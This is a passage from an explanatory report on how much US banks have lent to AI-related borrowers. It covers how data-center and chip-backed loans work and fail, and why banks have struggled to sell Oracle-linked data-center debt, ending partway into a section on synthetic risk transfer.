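The Federal Reserve Board's November *Financial Stability Report* includes many of the borrowers that the Chicago Fed had to leave out. Its figure of close to $1 trillion covers the largest US bank holding companies. The borrowers are large technology firms, data-center developers, utilities, and special-purpose entities and private credit vehicles related to advanced computing. International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) quotes the report's sentence in full.

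The sentence doesn't define exposure, give the number of banks or break the total down by type of borrower. The missing definition matters most because the Chicago Fed's figure for commitments was three times its figure for balances. The $1 trillion is probably mostly commitments. The same report uses commitments to measure bank lending to other financial institutions, which passed $2.8 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. If the $1 trillion were all balances, it would be almost seven times what software, energy and semiconductor companies together owed large banks a year earlier.

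If it does consist of commitments, and borrowers have drawn a third of them as in the Chicago Fed's data, they owe the banks about $330 billion. This is a rough guess, because the share drawn varies by borrower. A large technology company may leave its credit line untouched for years, while a developer halfway through a building has probably drawn much of its loan.

The date of the $1 trillion figure is also uncertain. The report came out on 13 November and used information available by 28 October, according to EconoTimes. Bank data usually take months to reach the Fed, and the report's figure for lending to financial institutions is from the second quarter. The $1 trillion may therefore be a June figure.

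Some of the exposure is very safe. For example, a credit line to Microsoft would count in full, although Microsoft could repay it from its ordinary software business. It is also unclear which loans to utilities the Fed counted. The Fed refers only to "utility companies", while EconoTimes describes them as utilities involved in advanced-computing finance. If the Fed counted all loans to utilities, its figure has the same overcount as the Chicago Fed's, but if it counted only those connected with data centers, much more of the $1 trillion depends on AI.

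The $1 trillion could leave out other exposure. It includes private credit vehicles that the Fed can connect to advanced computing, but a bank's loan to a general-purpose fund that later lent to a neocloud would be harder to spot. At the Fed's policy meeting on 27 and 28 October, several participants worried that supervisors' data "may not fully capture banks' indirect exposure" through nonbank lenders, according to an International Business Times report on the minutes.

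The $2.8 trillion covers commitments to all kinds of financial institutions, including mortgage companies and consumer lenders that have nothing to do with data centers, so it doesn't measure this missing part. Some of those commitments are presumably already in the $1 trillion, so adding the two figures would count them twice.

Three days before the report came out, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, gave a more cautious account in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026). She listed the largest bank holding companies among the institutions with some exposure to AI financing, alongside life insurers, pension funds and others. She called most of these institutions well capitalized, but said the deals were so complex that it was hard to judge whether the parties could meet their obligations to one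 another.

"Some exposure" and "close to $1 trillion" can describe the same loans. A total of $1 trillion would be nearly 60% of the $1.7 trillion of tier 1 capital implied by the Chicago Fed's ratios, and a higher share if the Fed counted fewer banks. That is a large exposure, but it is not an estimate of how much the banks could lose.

### The Wells Fargo estimate

In a third estimate, Wells Fargo's bank-stock analysts put AI-driven loans at 10% of commercial and industrial lending, or 17% including loans to adjacent companies. These figures come from *Wells Fargo research note on Bank loans to AI*, an investor's summary on a Motley Fool discussion forum. The summary cites debt sales in the second quarter of 2026, so the research dates from the middle of the year or later.

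A forum post is a weak source, and this one omits most of the information needed to interpret its percentages. It is unclear whether they refer to all US banks or only some, to commitments or balances, or to existing loans or new ones. The post also doesn't define "AI-driven" loans or "adjacent" companies.

The Chicago Fed's percentages imply that large banks had about $3.5 trillion of commercial and industrial commitments in late 2025. On that base, 10% would be about $350 billion and 17% about $590 billion. If the percentages are shares of balances, not commitments, the dollar amounts would be much smaller.

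The Chicago Fed's share, 13%, falls between the two, which suggests that the analysts were looking at lending on a similar scale. But it doesn't confirm either estimate, because it includes the payroll company and the gas utility, which no analyst would call AI-driven, and because Wells Fargo may have included borrowers that the industry codes leave out.

The two also counted AI lending for different reasons. The forum summary presents it as good news for bank shareholders, because new loans raise banks' earnings. The Chicago Fed was looking for ways that banks could lose money. A fast-growing loan book can raise earnings for years before any losses appear.

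### Figures from individual banks

Six of the biggest US banks (Bank of America, Citi, Goldman Sachs, JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo) are among the largest backers of data centers, according to *How banks are navigating the AI data center backlash* (Crosman, 2026). Local opposition to the projects hasn't slowed these banks down, but it has made them rethink how they manage the risks.

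Bank of America almost certainly doesn't account for a quarter of the Fed's $1 trillion, although the headline of *Inside Bank of America's $250 billion in data center funding* (Crosman, 2026) gives that impression. In late 2025, all the large banks together had committed about $450 billion to three entire industries, and one bank is unlikely to have lent more than half that amount to data centers alone.

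"Funding" can include much more than lending. Suppose a bank arranges a $10 billion bond sale for a hyperscaler, then organizes a $5 billion construction loan and keeps $1 billion of it. The bank could fairly say that it helped provide $15 billion of funding, but its exposure to the two deals would be $1 billion. Karen Fang, who leads the Bank of America initiative, also told Crosman that the initiative isn't just about AI, so some of the money may be for other purposes.

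The useful figures for an investor in a particular bank are how much it has committed to data-center developers, neoclouds and their funders, how much of that they have drawn, and how much the bank has sold to others. A headline funding total shows none of these, and is a better guide to the fees a bank hopes to earn than to its possible losses.

### Why the step from $450 billion to $1 trillion doesn't measure growth

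The table sets the estimates side by side.

| Source | Lenders | Borrowers | What it measures | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Fed | Banks with at least $100 billion in assets | Software, energy and semiconductor companies | Commercial and industrial commitments | Late 2025 | About $450 billion |
| Chicago Fed | Same | Same | Commercial and industrial balances | Late 2025 | About $150 billion |
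| MSCI, cited by the Chicago Fed | Banks | Data centers | One year of lending | Year to third quarter of 2025 | $14.9 billion |
| Federal Reserve, reported by EconoTimes | Largest bank holding companies | Large technology firms, developers, special-purpose entities, private credit vehicles, utilities | Exposure, probably mostly commitments | Between mid-2026 and October 2026 | Close to $1 trillion |
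| *Wells Fargo research note on Bank loans to AI* | Unclear | AI-driven companies; with adjacent ones | Share of commercial and industrial loans | Mid-2026 or later | 10%; 17% |
| Bank of America, reported by Crosman | One bank | Data centers | Funding, which may include money from others | August 2026 | $250 billion |

The Chicago Fed's $450 billion and the Federal Reserve's $1 trillion are different measures, so comparing them doesn't show that banks more than doubled their AI lending in a year. Suppose a bank has committed $50 million to a small payroll software company and $100 million to a data-center developer, secured on the developer's land. The Chicago Fed would count the $50 million, because the borrower publishes software, and leave out the $100 million, because it is a real estate loan. The Federal Reserve would presumably count only the $100 million, so the bank's AI exposure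 would appear to double without any new lending.

The earlier trend also makes a doubling hard to believe. The Chicago Fed's measure grew by an average of about 6% a year from 2015 to late 2025. To reach $1 trillion by the fall of 2026, it would have had to grow by more than 120% in about a year.

Commitments have probably still grown, because technology companies and developers borrowed far more in 2026 than in any earlier year, and banks arranged or provided part of that money. If commitments under the Chicago Fed's definition grew by 25%, four times their usual pace, they would now total about $560 billion. That growth would explain only a fifth of the gap between the two figures, and the rest would come from counting different borrowers. The growth rate will stay unknown until someone repeats one of the two counts using the same definition.

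## How does a data-center loan work, and how can it fail?

A bank that finances a data center usually lends to a new company whose only asset is the building site. The bank expects its money back within about five years, once the building is earning rent and a long-term lender takes over the debt. The loan can fail if the building doesn't earn that rent or if no long-term lender will take over the debt.

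### From lease to refinancing

A hypothetical site costs $1 billion before the tenant installs any chips. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026) puts the cost of an AI data center without its computers at $8 million to $14 million per megawatt. At $12 million per megawatt, the site would have a capacity of about 83 megawatts.

The developer signs a tenant first. Hyperscalers usually lease a whole building for 10 to 15 years and pay $100 to $150 per kilowatt each month, according to the *Data Center E-Primer* (2026) from the CRE Finance Council, the trade association for commercial real estate lenders. At $100 per kilowatt, the site earns $100 million a year. Hyperscalers often pay the property taxes, insurance and maintenance as well, so nearly all of the rent can go toward the debt.

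The developer then sets up a special-purpose entity to own the site and take out the loan. If the project fails, the lenders can take it over but usually have little or no claim on the developer's other properties. Some lenders also make the developer guarantee that it will finish the building, especially if the building has no tenant yet, according to the loan broker Commercial Loan Direct's *Data Center Construction Financing in 2026*.

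Suppose a developer puts $200 million into a data center and a bank commits the remaining $800 million. The loan would cover 80% of the cost, the top of the usual 60 to 80% range for project loans in Foley & Lardner's *Financing the Data Center Boom*. The CRE Finance Council gives a range of 55 to 65% for senior construction loans, with junior lenders and preferred shareholders supplying another 15 to 25%. A bank that provided the whole $800 million would therefore be taking more risk than usual.

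The developer may have borrowed its $200 million too. *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (Messina, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) describes holding-company loans, in which the developer's parent borrows against its shares in the project. The construction lender still has first claim on the site, but the developer has less of its own money to lose.

Before paying out any money, the bank asks for the signed lease, a construction contract with a guaranteed maximum price, an appraisal, and reports from technical and environmental consultants. It then releases the money in stages as the work progresses, and the borrower pays only interest. The loan typically runs three to five years, according to Messina and colleagues. Once the tenant is paying rent, the borrower replaces the loan with cheaper long-term debt, such as a syndicated loan or bonds backed by the rent.

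| Stage | What the borrower owes the bank | What the bank can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bank has committed, borrower has drawn nothing | Nothing | Nothing, but it can refuse to pay out if the borrower misses a condition |
| Building under construction | A growing share of the $800 million | The land, the unfinished building, the project's contracts and any completion guarantee |
| Building finished, tenant paying | $800 million | The building and the rent |
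| Loan refinanced | Nothing, unless the bank joins the new loan | Nothing, unless the bank joins the new loan |

The bank is most vulnerable late in construction, when it has paid out most of the loan and its collateral is a building that produces no income yet.

In April 2026, for example, the developer DataBank borrowed $2 billion for three buildings near Dallas that it had already leased to one technology company, according to CoStar News' *DataBank lands its biggest construction loan yet for Dallas data centers* (2026). The Japanese bank MUFG led the lenders, according to Construction Owners' *DataBank Lands $2 Billion Loan for Dallas Data Center Expansion* (2026), so some of the risk probably lies outside US banks. The buildings will have 180 megawatts of capacity, according to the same site's *DataBank Lands $2B for Texas Data Center* (2026). Even at Cleary Gottlieb's highest figure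 of $14 million per megawatt, they would cost about $2.5 billion, and the loan would cover 80% of that. DataBank hasn't named the tenant, so outsiders can't judge how safe the loan is.

### What the rent has to cover

Suppose a long-term lender now offers the $1 billion site a new $800 million loan at 6.5% interest, which the borrower will repay in equal annual installments over 15 years. The standard formula is:

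Annual payment = loan × rate ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + rate)^years)

This gives an annual payment of about $85 million. In the first year, $52 million of that is interest and $33 million repays the loan. The rent of $100 million covers the payment 1.18 times, a figure lenders call the debt service coverage ratio.

As a rough guide for monitoring data-center bonds, the CRE Finance Council treats coverage below 1.25 as a yellow flag and below 1.15 as a red one. At 1.18, the example loan already has a yellow flag, and a 3% fall in rent would take it below 1.15. A lender that required 1.25 would lend only about $750 million.

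Now suppose the tenant leaves in the first year and the owner finds another who pays $60 million in rent. Lenders value the site by dividing its rent by the yield, which is the yearly return a buyer would want. The table uses yields of 8% and 10%; the second is the top of the range that rating agencies have recently used for hyperscale sites.

| | Original tenant | New tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Net rent | $100 million | $60 million |
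| Payment due | $85 million | $85 million |
| Coverage | 1.18 | 0.71 |
| Value at 8% yield | $1.25 billion | $750 million |
| Value at 10% yield | $1 billion | $600 million |

The new rent covers the $52 million of interest but falls $25 million short of the full payment. The lender could let the borrower pay only interest for a while and hope that rents recover. If it sold the site for $750 million instead, it would lose $50 million, plus legal costs and any interest it missed while the building was empty. If buyers demanded a 10% yield, it would lose $200 million.

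The risk shrinks as the borrower repays. After two years the borrower owes $732 million, which is less than the site is worth even with the new tenant at an 8% yield, and after five years it owes $612 million. A construction loan doesn't shrink this way because the borrower pays only interest, so the bank that financed the building bears the risk while the debt is largest.

### Why the tenant's credit matters more than the developer's

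If the developer goes bankrupt after the building is finished, the lender can take over the special-purpose entity, and the tenant still owes $100 million a year. If the tenant goes bankrupt, the rent stops, and even a prosperous developer can walk away from its $200 million and leave the lender with an empty building. The developer's skill and finances matter most during construction, because the tenant owes nothing until the building is finished.

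Two projects involving the investment firm Blue Owl show how much the tenant matters. In October 2025, a company owned by Blue Owl's funds and Meta raised more than $27 billion of debt for Hyperion, a Louisiana campus that Meta leases, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *An Introduction to US Data Center Financing Structures for AI Infrastructure Development*. *Neocloud Contagion* (Kollmann, 2026) cites a Business Insider report from four months later that Blue Owl had failed to raise enough money for a $4 billion Pennsylvania data center meant for CoreWeave. Investors may also have become more cautious by then, but the second project was only about a seventh of the size.

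### A hyperscaler's credit line and a neocloud's chip loan

A corporate credit line to a hyperscaler is much simpler. As with a corporate bond, the whole company owes the money, usually without pledging collateral, so the bank doesn't need to inspect the building site or read the lease.

Lenders earn less for this safety. *AI data center boom sparks fears of glut amid lending frenzy* (Callanan and Seligson, 2025) reports that hyperscalers' bonds have sometimes paid only about 1 percentage point more than US Treasury bonds. The Hyperion debt paid about 2.25 points above Treasuries, even though Meta is the tenant and has given a residual-value guarantee. If Meta leaves and certain conditions are met, it will pay any shortfall between the campus's value at that time and an agreed amount. Investors wanted the extra interest partly because Meta's rent and conditional guarantee protect them less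 than a promise from Meta to repay the whole debt would.

Neoclouds often borrow against their chips. CoreWeave took out its first such loan, for $2.3 billion, in August 2023. The company uses such loans to buy GPUs, rents them to a customer under a multi-year contract, and repays the lender from the customer's payments. The customer usually has to pay even if it leaves the chips idle. Lenders typically provide 70 to 80% of the chips' value, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells advice to such lenders.

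The customer's credit matters even more for a chip-backed loan than a tenant's does for a building loan. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion chip-backed loan supported by a contract from Meta, while its unsecured bonds yielded about 10%. On the full $8.5 billion, the difference would come to about $350 million a year in interest. The chips account for little of that difference. On broadly the same hardware, CoreWeave pays 2.25 points above a benchmark interest rate when its customer is a hyperscaler and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it when the customer is weaker, according to the venture capital firm Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026).

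Chip loans also have to be much shorter than building loans. If a neocloud borrows $750 million at 5.9% to buy $1 billion of chips and repays it over five years, it owes about $178 million a year. Borrowing the same amount against a building on the terms above would cost about $80 million a year.

The chip lender and the building lender can obstruct each other. Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026) describes how one company may borrow for the campus and another for the chips inside it. If the neocloud stops paying, the chip lender needs a building with power to keep the chips earning money, while the building lender wants either rent or the hall cleared for a new tenant. A&O Shearman's *How data center financing rewrites the rulebook* warns that the interests of construction, equipment and real estate lenders often conflict, so they have to negotiate their rights in advance.

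### Delays in power and permits

A developer with a signed lease and plenty of money can still fail to get electricity or permits. Projects completed in 2022 took five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operations, compared with less than three years in 2008, according to Cleary Gottlieb. Transformers take 70 to 100 weeks to arrive, according to the CRE Finance Council. In July 2026, New York State paused environmental permits for hyperscale data centers for up to a year.

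Data-center projects are often delayed. In 2026, at least 47 large US projects had been delayed, failed to win approval or been withdrawn by mid-October, according to 아이뉴스24's *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어* (2026), a Korean account of a Financial Times story. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported in July that as much as half of the year's planned capacity could be late. Shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten even projects backed by big technology companies, according to *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026).

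For the $1 billion site, a year's delay after the borrower has drawn the whole loan would cost $52 million in interest, about a quarter of the developer's investment, and $100 million in lost rent. The bigger danger is losing the tenant. Cleary Gottlieb warns that a delay can give the tenant the right to cancel the lease, and that any guarantee of the rent may then never take effect. For example, Anthropic may be able to cancel a $45 billion contract with the British company Nscale if Nscale can't fund a data center in West Virginia or misses its deadline, according to 아이뉴스24.

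The shortage of power also protects lenders to data centers that are already running, since a dissatisfied tenant has few other places to go. It has made land with a grid connection so valuable that some lenders, particularly in Western Europe, now finance it before the developer has a tenant, according to Clifford Chance. The land will keep its value as collateral only as long as power stays scarce. US construction lenders, by contrast, typically want tenants for about 60% of a building's capacity before they lend.

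### Weak tenants and short contracts

Hyperscalers are unlikely to default on their rent, but neoclouds are much weaker tenants. CoreWeave's shares fell 23.6% in one week in October, according to 아이뉴스24. It also cites a report in The Information that some industry executives expect only seven to ten of the several hundred neoclouds to remain. If that happens, buyers would take over some of the others and might keep paying the rent, but many landlords would lose their tenants.

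The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a default risk of about 20% a year. If that risk stayed constant, CoreWeave would have less than a 4% chance of completing a 15-year lease without defaulting. The true chance is surely higher, because insurance prices overstate the risk and a company that survives its early years usually becomes safer. But a landlord shouldn't consider 15 years of rent from a tenant like CoreWeave as safe as the same rent from Microsoft.

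The neoclouds' customer contracts are also much shorter than their leases. Some neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for a few years or only a few hours, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. If demand falls, the customers can leave and the neocloud still owes the rent. Lenders now ask for more protection, such as a guarantee from an investment-grade company or upfront collateral. Google, for example, has conditionally guaranteed the rent the neocloud Fluidstack owes the developer TeraWulf, and Nvidia has begun to guarantee some neoclouds' revenue.

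A lease can also end before the loan does, even with a strong tenant. If the tenant of the $1 billion site signed for only 10 years, the borrower would still owe about $354 million when the lease expired. That is less than half of the site's value with a $60 million tenant, so a shorter lease can be manageable if the borrower repays the loan steadily. It is much more dangerous when most of the principal falls due at the end of the loan.

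### Chips that lose value

Chips lose value faster and less predictably than buildings. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of a GPU at about seven years but reports that some people think it could be as short as three. Futurum's *Is the NVIDIA DSX Reference Design the Real Collateral* points out that lenders can predict how buildings and aircraft lose value over decades, whereas Nvidia releases a new generation of chips about once a year, which cuts the value of the previous one.

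In the example of the $750 million chip loan, the neocloud still owes about $476 million after two years. If its customer fails at that point and the chips sell for half their original price, the lender recovers everything except its costs. If they sell for 30%, the lender loses $176 million.

So far, older chips have held up better than pessimists feared. *Compute is revenue*, a June 2026 paper from the Singaporean bank UOB, found that rental prices were rising for both Nvidia's latest chips and the A100, which came out in 2020. Customers who don't need the fastest hardware still use the A100 to run finished models. This is good evidence that a six-year-old chip can earn money when computing is scarce.

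It is much weaker evidence about what chips would sell for in a bust. A neocloud's customers are most likely to fail when demand for AI computing falls. The lender would then be trying to sell the chips it holds as collateral while other neoclouds were selling theirs and prices were low.

New chips can make a data center building obsolete as well as the old chips inside it, so a lender that financed only the building is still exposed. Refitting an older 10-megawatt data center for liquid cooling costs $50 million to $100 million, according to the CRE Finance Council. At that rate, refitting an 83-megawatt site would cost $415 million to $830 million, and the upper figure is more than the original loan. A new AI data center should already have liquid cooling, but its owner can't know what chips will need in 2036.

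### Buildings with few other uses

An empty data center is harder to fill than an empty warehouse because it is useful only to someone who needs a lot of computing power in that place. The Chicago Fed calls this exit risk and warns that finding a new tenant for a highly specialized building may be "difficult or infeasible." Much of the construction money goes into electrical and cooling equipment that would be worth little to a tenant that doesn't need computing power.

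Rating agencies disagree about how much a data center will be worth at the final maturity of the bonds it backs. Moody's counts only the value of the land, according to the CRE Finance Council. Other agencies estimate what the building could still earn. Moody's assumption is probably too harsh for a site with a good grid connection, since a buyer would pay for the power supply even if it had to replace the cooling. It may be about right for a remote site built to one tenant's design.

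So little data-center space is vacant now that a landlord who lost a single tenant to bankruptcy would probably have several others interested. The $60 million rent in the example is more plausible in a general bust, when many landlords would be looking for tenants at once.

### When nobody will refinance

A construction loan can fail even if the building opens on time and the tenant pays every month. The borrower can't repay $800 million from a few years' rent, so it needs a new lender when the loan comes due. Callanan and Seligson reported in December 2025 that many data centers under construction would need refinancing in three to five years, and that credit might be scarcer by then.

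If interest rates for such loans rose from 6.5% to 8.5%, the annual payment on $800 million would rise to $96 million, and the rent would barely cover it. A lender that wanted the original coverage of 1.18 would lend only about $707 million, and the developer would have to find the other $93 million. With the $60 million tenant, even a lender charging 6.5% would lend only $480 million. The gap would be $320 million, more than the developer had originally invested, so the developer would have little reason to fill it.

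The market for long-term debt may also be too small to refinance these loans. Data-center securitizations, which are bonds repaid from rent, came to about $26 billion in 2025, and analysts at several banks expect $30 billion to $40 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to the CRE Finance Council. If all the debt in Stefan Hepp's figure of $250 billion for project and data-center finance came due over five years, borrowers would have to replace an average of $50 billion a year. Some of that debt is already long-term, and insurers and private funds can refinance part of the rest. But JPMorgan's Scott Wilcoxen told Callanan and Seligson that borrowers would need all of these markets because the deals had grown too large for any one of them.

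Long-term debt can also come due within a few years. In November 2025, the developer QTS sold $3.5 billion of bonds backed by its data centers, with an initial term of two years and three optional one-year extensions. Investors in those bonds could face the same refinancing problem by 2030.

Some borrowers have asked for loans that would be especially hard to refinance. Two private credit lenders told Callanan and Seligson that developers had asked to borrow more than 100% of construction cost, and in one case 150%. That developer argued that the building would be worth much more once it was earning rent. This is partly true, since the $1 billion site is worth $1.25 billion with its first tenant at an 8% yield. But a $1.5 billion loan would still exceed that value, and the annual payment would be about $160 million against $100 million of rent. Even a loan for exactly 100% of cost would require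 $106 million a year and leave the developer with none of its own money at stake.

The article doesn't report that anyone agreed to these requests, and lenders seem less likely to agree now. *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported in October that fear and exasperation among AI's lenders were growing noticeably. More caution should make new loans safer, but it makes existing loans riskier because borrowers need new loans to pay them off.

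### Measuring what the chips produce

A lender to a power plant can read a meter to see how much electricity the plant produces. Holovach (2026), in *Banks financing the AI build-out should learn from power markets*, argues that banks cannot monitor the chips they finance in this way, but that reporting standards modeled on the energy industry's could let them. A bank would then know if a neocloud's chips were breaking down or standing idle, perhaps months before a missed payment.

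Choosing a unit of computing power is hard because two groups of chips can differ in speed, in how well they work together and in the tasks they run, whereas a megawatt-hour is the same whether it comes from a gas turbine or a dam. Symmetric Research, a firm promoting its own solution, proposes a Standard Compute Unit that adjusts for these differences and for energy use. It argues that lenders now charge borrowers extra because they can't compare one data center's performance with another's.

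The rating agency KBRA's *AI Credit* argues that the quality of these loans depends less on the hardware alone than on how durable the cash flow is, which is a reason to expect less from such a measure. If Meta has to pay for five years whether or not it uses the chips, a lender learns little about repayment from how heavily they are used. Output matters more when a neocloud rents to many small customers for short periods, because idle chips then mean lost revenue almost immediately.

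A lender that could measure a data center's computing output perfectly would still need to know its price. Most large buyers of computing negotiate privately and pay something other than the advertised rate, according to BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*. A power plant's lender can estimate revenue by multiplying the plant's output by a published electricity price, but a chip lender often can't do the equivalent. Newer chips could also halve what customers would pay for the output of a set of GPUs, even if the set produced as much in its fourth year as in its first.

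## Why have banks had trouble passing the loans on?

Banks have struggled to sell some of their largest data-center loans because too many of them depend on one tenant, Oracle. Lenders willing to take on Oracle risk soon had as much as they wanted. The banks that arranged the loans have had to keep more of the debt than they planned or offer discounts, and they are now trying other ways to reduce their risk.

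### Underwriting and syndication

Banks seldom intend to keep all of a very large loan. One or more lead banks promise the borrower the full amount (underwriting), then sell most of it to other lenders (syndication). This lets the borrower start building without waiting for dozens of lenders to agree. The lead banks earn a fee and bear the risk that other lenders will pay less than expected for the loan.

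Suppose a bank underwrites a $1 billion loan for a fee of 1.5%, or $15 million, and plans to keep $100 million of the loan. If other lenders buy the remaining $900 million at full price, the fee is profit. If they pay 97 cents on the dollar, the bank loses $27 million on the sale, or $12 million after counting the fee. At 90 cents, it loses $90 million on the sale, six times its fee.

A bank can also put off selling a loan. US accounting rules require the bank to mark the loan down to the market price if it plans to sell, but usually not if it plans to hold. Keeping the loan can therefore look cheaper than selling, at least while the borrower is paying.

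Construction loans are especially hard to sell because the buyer also takes on the duty to lend the undrawn part. Under the loan market's usual convention, the seller bears the discount on the whole commitment, including the undrawn part. If a developer has drawn $30 million of a $100 million commitment and the bank sells it at 90 cents on the dollar, the discount is $10 million, so the bank receives only $20 million for the $30 million it has lent.

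### Limits on a borrower, and on its tenant

Banks cap how much they lend to any one borrower or industry. By law, a national bank can generally lend no more than 15% of its capital to one borrower, plus another 10% against collateral that is easy to sell. Internal limits are usually tighter, and a careful bank applies them to tenants too. Each data-center campus typically has its own special-purpose entity, so a bank that lends $1 billion to each of three campuses has three borrowers. If Oracle rents all three, repayment of the full $3 billion depends on Oracle.

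Loans for new data centers have become so large that individual banks are reaching these limits, according to The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, which draws on a Financial Times report. Project Finance International's *DC deals go short* reports that some project-finance bankers feared data centers would take over their entire loan book. A bank in that position may turn down a loan it considers safe.

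### The $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin

In September 2025, JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG were leading a debt package of about $38 billion for two Oracle-linked data center campuses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Ready $38 Billion of Debt for Oracle-Tied Data Centers* (2025). The Edge Singapore reported that $23.25 billion was to go to the Texas campus and $14.75 billion to the Wisconsin campus. Vantage Data Centers is developing both, and Oracle plans to use them to supply computing to OpenAI as part of the Stargate venture. Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs, BNP Paribas, Société Générale and the Japanese bank SMBC took portions of the debt after the first round of underwriting.

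The loans run for four years, can be extended for two more, and require only interest payments during construction, according to the financial news site Parameter. The lenders also accepted little equity to absorb losses. An earlier plan for the Texas campus combined $22 billion of debt with $3 billion from two investment firms, according to Capital Brief's *JP Morgan and MUFG to lead US$22b data centre financing deal*. Debt would have covered 88% of the cost, above the usual maximum of 80%.

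Demand seemed strong at first. Bloomberg Law reported that banks and private credit firms were competing to underwrite such deals. In November 2025, about 20 banks agreed to lend another $18 billion for an Oracle-linked campus in New Mexico, which they also planned to sell on, according to Bloomberg Law's *Banks Lend $18 Billion for Oracle-Tied Data Center in New Mexico* (2025). That loan's four administrative agents, SMBC, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, took on this additional Oracle risk before they had finished selling their loans from the first package.

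By May 2026, JPMorgan and MUFG had spent more than six months trying to distribute the $38 billion, according to Tech Newsday's *Banks look to offload AI data centre debt* (2026). Some banks had tried to sell their portions to nonbank investors at a discount.

A sound loan can be slow to sell because of its size. If each buyer took $1 billion, a very large position for most lenders, the package would need 38 buyers and the New Mexico loan another 18. The discounts are stronger evidence of trouble, because they mean some banks chose a definite loss over keeping the loans.

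### Why buyers already had enough Oracle

The three loans total about $56 billion. Oracle had also raised $18 billion by selling its own bonds, according to The Decoder, so investors had been offered about $74 billion of debt that depended on the company. A fund that bought the bonds and then part of the Texas loan would have depended on Oracle for repayment of both, and the loan also carried construction risk.

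Oracle's credit has since weakened. S&P cut its rating to one notch above junk in July 2026, according to *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现* (高, 华尔街见闻). In its first fiscal quarter, Oracle invested $28.5 billion and had negative free cash flow of $5.4 billion, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). On 3 November, the company priced another $20 billion of shares and bonds. The new bonds compete with the banks' loans for investors and are easier to trade.

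Insurance against an Oracle default costs about 3% a year, which could exceed a bank's margin on the loan. Morgan Stanley charged the data-center company Core Scientific 2.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate for a one-year loan, according to Project Finance International. A bank with a similar margin on an Oracle-linked loan would lose money by insuring all of it. The insurance also wouldn't pay out if the building were finished late but Oracle remained solvent.

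### What has happened since May

In September 2026, 高 reported that the sale of the $18 billion New Mexico loan had stalled, with banks quoting 89 to 91 cents on the dollar. Lenders would lose $1.6 billion to $2 billion by selling the whole loan at those prices. Instead, they were still holding more Oracle-linked debt than they had intended.

The New Mexico campus, Project Jupiter, then ran into more serious trouble. Its power permits are late, and Oracle has sent the developer a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control should excuse or delay its obligations. On 10 September, Oracle had described the project as "definitely on track", according to Ehsan. By mid-November the expected price of the loan had fallen to about 85 cents on the dollar, according to *銀行甩賣AI數據中心債務* (2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 that cites the Financial Times.

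The Texas and Wisconsin loans have held up better. Société Générale was trying to sell about $300 million of them in mid-November, and the quotes were still above 90 cents on the dollar. People familiar with the sales told the Financial Times that the banks were selling mainly to manage their portfolios, not to get rid of bad loans. Sellers have a reason to say so, but the gap between the two prices gives the claim some support, because buyers are demanding a bigger discount on the project with a known problem.

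Even 90 cents on the dollar is a large discount for a loan on which the borrower hasn't missed a payment. A buyer who pays that price and is repaid in full four years later earns about 2.7 percentage points a year on top of the interest. Part of the discount reflects a general rise in the cost of data-center debt. The extra yield on five-year, A-rated data-center bonds rose from 1.95 percentage points in the first quarter of 2026 to 2.57 in the three months to early November, according to CRE Finance Council figures in The Korea Daily's *AI investment risk* (2026). That rise would take two or three cents off the price of a four-year loan. The rest of the discount presumably reflects concerns about Oracle, the unfinished construction and the difficulty of reselling such a large loan.

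The price can also be read as a forecast of defaults. A price of 90 cents would be fair if one loan in four defaulted and lenders lost 40% of what they were owed on each. Buyers, like the sellers of default insurance, probably expect fewer defaults than that. If all $56 billion of the loans fell to 90 cents, the paper loss would be $5.6 billion, spread across dozens of American and foreign banks. That would hurt some lenders' profits but equal only about 0.3% of the large US banks' combined tier 1 capital.

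### The ING auction

On 5 November, the Dutch bank ING was reported to be offering a dozen data-center loans, worth about $500 million, in a single auction. Sealed bids were due on 19 November. Ehsan writes that such batch sales are rare because banks usually sell loans quietly and one at a time. International Business Times' *ING Is Reportedly Selling $500 Million In Data Center Loans* (2026) notes that banks routinely sell loans to free capital or reduce their exposure to an industry. This sale was unusual because every loan in it was for a data center.

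Only $25 million of the pool is tied to the New Mexico campus. Adding Société Générale's $300 million brings the Oracle-linked debt known to be in the two sales to about $325 million, less than 1% of the $56 billion. The sales may help set a price for the rest, but they transfer very little of the banks' risk.

European banks are selling too. When a foreign bank sells to an American fund, US banks' exposure doesn't change, but the sales matter to US banks because foreign banks have been among their main partners in these loans. If those partners stop buying, a US bank that underwrites the loan for the next campus will have to keep more of it. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have both begun reviewing banks' data-center loans, according to 星島日報.

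### Synthetic risk transfer

A bank that can't sell its loans at a good price can try to sell only the risk. In a synthetic risk transfer, also called a significant risk transfer (SRT), the bank pays investors to cover the first losses on a pool of loans that stay on its books. JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and SMBC were among the banks exploring private sales and risk transfers for data-center debt in May, according to Tech Newsday.

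Take a bank with a $1 billion pool whose investors cover the first $125 million of losses:

| Losses on the pool | Investors pay | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $60 million | Nothing |
| $125 million | $125 million | Nothing |
| $150 million | $125 million | $25 million |
| $300 million | $125 million | $175 million |

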